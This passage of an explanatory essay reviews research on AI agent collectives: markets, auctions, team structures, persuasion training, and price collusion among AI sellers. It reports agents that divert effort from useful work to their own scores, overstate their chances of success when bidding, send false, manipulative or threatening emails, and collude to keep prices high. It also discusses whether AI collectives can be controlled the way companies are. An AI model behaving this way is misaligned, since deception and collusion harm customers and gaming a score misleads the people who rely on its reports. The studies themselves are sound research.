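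Prices partly discourage agents from cutting back on useful work. If agents everywhere cut back, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make each additional unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have more reason to do it.

But in this model diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce all firms' profits without affecting the agents' scores. Suppose the disaster would destroy half of all output. If its probability rises from zero to 20%, an agent expects its firm to keep only 90% of its profits. Useful work that was worth 10 to the agent is now worth 9, while the score is worth as much as before, so the agent diverts more. The economy can therefore have two equilibria, one with little diversion and high profits and another with a lot of diversion and low profits.

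The discipline in this model works through wages, rather than through rivals taking a firm's customers or driving it out of business. It affects only agents that care about profit to some extent. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices altogether.

Pinter also considers one AI controller that directs the agents at many firms. The controller would notice that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which is a reason to divert more, but it would also take into account more of the damage from a disaster, which is a reason to divert less. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore make the problem better or worse. To gauge the likely size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures. Their central answers implied little diversion, but AI models are not neutral judges of how far people can trust AI agents.

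### Companies as models of superintelligence

Most of the evidence about rivalry comes from human institutions, so its relevance to AI collectives depends on how closely they resemble those institutions. AI Impacts argues that institutions are worth studying because people have built them, they often outperform any individual, and people have long experience of trying to control them. History might show, for example, whether a group can be controlled without making it less capable. But some methods of controlling people, such as fences, would not stop a program from spreading. Even among people, larger groups are not always better. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, groups outperformed individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

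Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the comparison is misleading. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* objects that companies are far better than individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner, but much less impressive at work that requires one very good judgement. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

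Companies also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a bad chief executive, which suggests that investors recognised the problem before the board acted. By contrast, when a strong chess program makes a strange move, even a grandmaster should assume that the move is good. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be like the chess program across a much wider range of activities, and to have perfectly coordinated copies, which no company has.

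A reply on the AI Impacts page accepts that companies fall well short of this but argues that they can still show how people have tried to constrain powerful agents in advance. The objection is also weaker for current AI agents, which make mistakes that people can recognise. If the objection is right about superintelligence, it weakens arguments on both sides. Monopolies' tendency to become lazy would be poor evidence that a single superintelligence would stagnate, and the ability of courts and competitors to restrain companies would be poor evidence that they could restrain a superintelligence.

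Yudkowsky also notes that much of the pressure on companies falls on individuals. An executive who breaks the law for the company's benefit may go to prison while the shareholders keep the profit. A collective of copies has no executives with private lives to protect, so a threat that works on a human company might have no effect on it.

### Which lessons carry over

A collective of AI agents most resembles human groups that failed because of something they didn't know or measure, and least resembles those whose members were pursuing their own interests.

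| What happened in a human group | Why it happened | Would copies with one shared aim have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Orange pickers slowed down when they shared their earnings equally | Each could rely on the others to do the work | Probably not |
| Mine owners and unions kept wasteful work rules | They could not agree on how to divide the gains | Probably not |
| A poultry company bred violent hens | It measured eggs and ignored fighting | Yes |
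| The atomic bomb project's leaders rejected thermal diffusion | They misjudged an untested method | Yes, and the copies would tend to agree with each other |
| Bakers did not know whether bread would sell at five in the morning | Nobody had tried it | Yes, but copies would make the trial easier to interpret |

The answers in the first two rows assume that all agents work for one owner. Many AI collectives will probably include agents from several companies. When a travel agency's AI agent negotiates with an airline's, it has a reason to conceal how much its customer would pay, even if neither agent has interests of its own. Shah thought principal–agent problems would also persist in an economy of separate AI services, each trained for a particular task. In such collectives, the conflicts that Dai hoped to remove would arise again because of who owns the agents or what tasks the agents were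 trained to do.

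## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

In 2026, the writer Rohit Krishnan gave the same tasks to AI agents arranged in three ways, as a single agent, a manager with a staff and a market, and compared the results in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis (combining material into one account).

In one arrangement, a strong model did every task alone. In another, a strong model acted as manager, splitting each task among three workers, looking for faults in their answers and revising the result. In the market, three models bid for each task. The program picked a winner, judged its answer and updated that model's reputation. If the answer failed, another model could try.

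| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Score on reasoning tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Manager with three workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |

The manager cost four times as much as the market and did worse. The market matched the single model overall for about a fifth less money. It was two points better at reasoning, so the single model must have been about one point better on average at the other ten tasks. Much of the market's lead in reasoning came from one probability problem, which only the market ever solved. Coding suited a single model that could consider a whole program at once. The manager did best on a coding task that divided easily into separate parts.

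Fifteen tasks written by one person aren't enough to show that markets beat managers by half a point. The difference in cost is too large to be explained by the scoring, but a manager that delegated less might have cost much less.

### How a model bids for work

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, describe the bidding in a similar market. Each model states the payment it wants if it succeeds and its chance of success. The operator then scores the bid as

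p × (value of the task − payment) − (1 − p) × penalty − running cost,

where p is the stated chance of success. Suppose that a task is worth 90 and a failure costs 30. A good model asks for 20, costs 5 to run and gives itself an 80% chance. It scores 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 − 5 = 45. A weaker model asks for 10, costs 1 and would succeed half the time. If it reports this accurately, it scores 24 and loses. If it gives itself a 90% chance, it scores 68 and wins a task it should not have. The actual rule discourages this by raising the penalty for confident bidders.

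Fradkin and Krishnan found that AI models predict their own performance poorly. Six models each solved between 75% and 81% of 93 real software problems, but their average predicted success rates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most overconfident. It also used about 31 times as much text as it had predicted, and operators pay by the amount of text.

On 50 of these problems, a market of the six models solved 29, while GPT-5.2 working alone with the same tools solved 24. Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the bidding with a central model that assigned each problem to one of the same six workers. This arrangement solved 27, and a repeat of the market solved only 23. The market's advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore probably came from having different models available, which a central model can also use. The two market runs differed by six problems, more than the gap between either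 run and the central model's result.

An auction may assign work better when models judge their own abilities more accurately. When each model received a summary of its past record before bidding, the models in the market solved 28 of the 50 problems. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) correct the models' stated confidence before the auction. Their system matched or beat single models and other ways of assigning work on five main tests. But GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 problems when it had better tools, including the ability to test its own work. That improvement was larger than any Fradkin and Krishnan got by changing who assigned the problems.

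### Agents that pay each other

When a market pays for whole tasks, the payments don't show which steps of a long task were useful. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) address this by making agents buy the right to act from one another. At each step, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker work on a maths problem. The planner wins the first step with a bid of 2, which it pays to the system. The solver bids 5 for the next step and pays the planner. The checker bids 8 for the last step, pays the solver and submits the correct answer, which earns 10. The planner and the solver each gain 3, and the checker gains 2.

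If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the other two still gain 3 each. But a checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt. If no other agent replaces it, the solver pays 5 and receives nothing, so the loss moves back towards the agent that caused it.

All the agents use the same model and differ only in their instructions and bids. They pay rent, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It also makes altered copies of rich agents and revised versions of failed ones. Each new agent bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it can bid, so the system tries it at least once.

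In mathematics, a group of agents limited to short answers averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by one unrestricted agent with the same model. In its best run, the group improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. The group did better than a single agent on questions about company accounts, averaging 52.5% compared with 45%. In designing how a chip should carry out its calculations, it beat a single agent by about 9% on a measure that combines energy use and delay.

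Qi and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without auctions, the average score on the financial questions fell from 52.5% to 48%. It fell to 33.5% without altered copies of successful agents, and to 26% without revised versions of failed ones. Selection therefore seems to have mattered more than bidding. An owner could delete and copy agents without a market, but would need another way to work out which agents deserved credit.

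*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar payment rule and compares it with control by a single agent. Agents buy a half-finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. In one test, agents searched four separate collections of documents and another agent wrote the answer.

| Arrangement | Model | Success rate | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
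|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | $0.35 |
| Market | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | $1.02 |
| Single agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | $10.60 |

The market gave most of the benefit of a stronger model at a tenth of the price. However, its agents had learned to bid from experience with these tasks, whereas the single agent only followed instructions. A central model also rated each agent's relevance before the bidding, so the market was partly directed from the centre. When the agents learned to bid by another method, the market succeeded only 40% of the time. In another test, which required combining facts from two of ten paragraphs, the market did no better than a single agent with the same model and cost about eight times as much.

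Gemp and colleagues also simulated a chain of translators without competitors, in which only one agent could do each step and a finished job paid $1. Without a rival, an agent bid almost nothing for the half-finished job, so the agent before it could not cover its costs and went bankrupt. The failures spread back along the chain until no work got done. With two agents per step, the chain worked under two of the four methods of learning to bid, and with four agents per step, it worked under all four methods.

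A market of agents needs rivals because it relies on prices to pay for useful work. A system in which a controller simply tells the next translator to start doesn't need them for that reason.

### When extra agents get in the way

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with a similar computing budget for each. None of the agents competed. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the problem as equals, and in others the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The table gives each team's change in performance compared with a single agent.

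| Task | Coordinator | Discussion among equals | Separate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations. Agents working separately also did much better, so central direction accounts for only part of the 81% gain.

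Planning in Minecraft requires steps in a fixed order. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent and asked another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Because the computing budget was fixed, the messages between agents used up computing power they needed for the task.

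Across all six types of task, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Krishnan's costly manager may therefore have done poorly because it divided work that one model could do, and a market that divided the same work into steps might have done poorly too.

### A tournament run from above

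Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses competition within an otherwise centrally directed system. A scientist sets the goal, and a supervising agent divides the work. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and picks a winner from each pair.

The system rates hypotheses with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, and each match transfers points from the loser to the winner. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Other agents combine and improve the best hypotheses, and one looks for recurring criticisms so that later proposals can avoid them.

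In this system, the hypotheses compete rather than the agents. An agent has no pay or budget to lose if its hypothesis comes last, so it has no reason to hide useful results from the others, as people in competing departments sometimes do. The system also reuses part of the work behind losing hypotheses. The ranking is only as reliable as the model that judges the matches. Laboratory experiments can correct it, but only for hypotheses that someone decides to test.

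### What agents do to win customers

The measure of success becomes more dangerous when it depends on persuading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each topic, a model wrote two versions, and 20 imaginary people, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the more popular version and, in one of their two methods, also on the audience's reasons.

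These are four of that method's results. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Gain | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | rose from 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | rose from 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | rose from 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | fell from 7.8% to 5.5% |

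El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful, but in one sales pitch the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Harmful messages of various kinds increased in nine of ten comparisons, though most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them 56% of the time.

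These results are better evidence about the effects of rewarding persuasion than about the effects of rivalry. Each pitch competed only with another pitch by the same model, and a monopolist could train its sales agent the same way. To show that rivalry makes the problem worse, an experiment would have to compare these models with models trained to reach a fixed sales target.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did have rivals. The models, usually four per simulation, each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They were told to make a profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails they exchanged, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to collude.

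About 65% of these bad emails contained false claims, but many of these may have been mistakes. The agents often failed to check their records, and Li and colleagues found no confirmed intent to deceive in the reasoning summaries they could examine. Intent was clearer in the roughly 21% of bad emails that involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

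Bad emails also seemed to provoke more bad emails. An agent that had recently received one from a competitor had about 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, although this correlation may have other causes.

### Rivals that stop competing

Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) was an early study of this in language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the problem back to much simpler pricing programs, which could also learn to charge more than the competitive price.

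In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI sellers the goal of maximising their long-term profits. Two sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price and three charged 36% more, so adding a third seller did not help customers. Four sellers charged only 11% more, and five only 3%.

Prices were usually closer to the competitive level when the sellers differed. They were 10% above that level when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and 7% above it when one had less information about past prices. Pairing a language model with a different kind of learning program reduced the gap to between 2% and 8%. But when a large language model was paired with a small one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, because the small model followed the large one's lead.

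High prices alone don't prove that sellers have formed a cartel. A cartel lasts only if its members expect punishment for undercutting the others. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a simulated market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the other seller's reaction with what it did in the original market.

Only one of nine pricing agents that worked from instructions alone punished the price cut. Many of the others followed fixed habits. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price by ten, as if the market used a different currency, some agents changed how far they priced above the competitive level. However, a small model trained against a rival that undercut it learned to punish cuts by matching them, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

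Customers overpay in either case, but the remedies differ. An owner can correct a bad habit by retraining the agent. If sellers keep prices high because they fear punishment, somebody has to change the incentives or bring in a new competitor. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them too high. Expected fines brought them close to the competitive level, and a new competitor lowered prices the most.

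An owner who divides copies of one model into rival teams therefore can't assume they will stay rivals. Keppo's results suggest using several teams built on different kinds of system. Those teams would also be less likely to make the same mistakes, but they would be harder to merge after the competition.

### From short tests to a famous problem

Most of these experiments used short tasks that could be scored immediately. This made the comparisons fair but left out many of the conditions in which rivals might be useful. For example, the experiments didn't test whether competition helps find out if customers want an untried product, or whether it keeps an organisation from becoming complacent over ten years. Many of the models were small or have since been surpassed. If the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues found still holds, better models will gain less from teamwork on the same tasks,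 but they will be able to attempt longer tasks where teamwork might help.

The agents also competed mostly as individuals. Li and colleagues left out the simulation's rounds between teams. Jordan and colleagues compared groups of people that had a rival with groups that had only a target, but none of these experiments did the same with AI teams. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to divide work inside a collective than for deciding whether the collective needs a competitor.

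A much larger collective solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about a century of work by one agent. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

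The agents solved a very hard problem while all working for one company on one goal, so the collective did not need competing owners. That is strong evidence that a large directed collective can make discoveries. But mathematics is unusually well suited to central direction, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for customers or experiments. And since nobody ran the same agents as competing teams, the result doesn't show which arrangement would have been faster.

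OpenAI also had outside rivals. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, a rival gave OpenAI useful information. If OpenAI is right, two groups worked on closely related proofs without sharing what they knew, and probably duplicated some work. Not all of the effort was wasted, though, because in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force. Terence Tao (2026) discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

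A computer can check such proofs, so a race between mathematicians need not produce the kind of faulty work that Hill and Stein found among rushed protein models. The race can still make people more secretive. A mathematician who suspects that an AI company might benefit from unpublished ideas has good reason to keep those ideas out of the company's tools, even if the suspicion is wrong.
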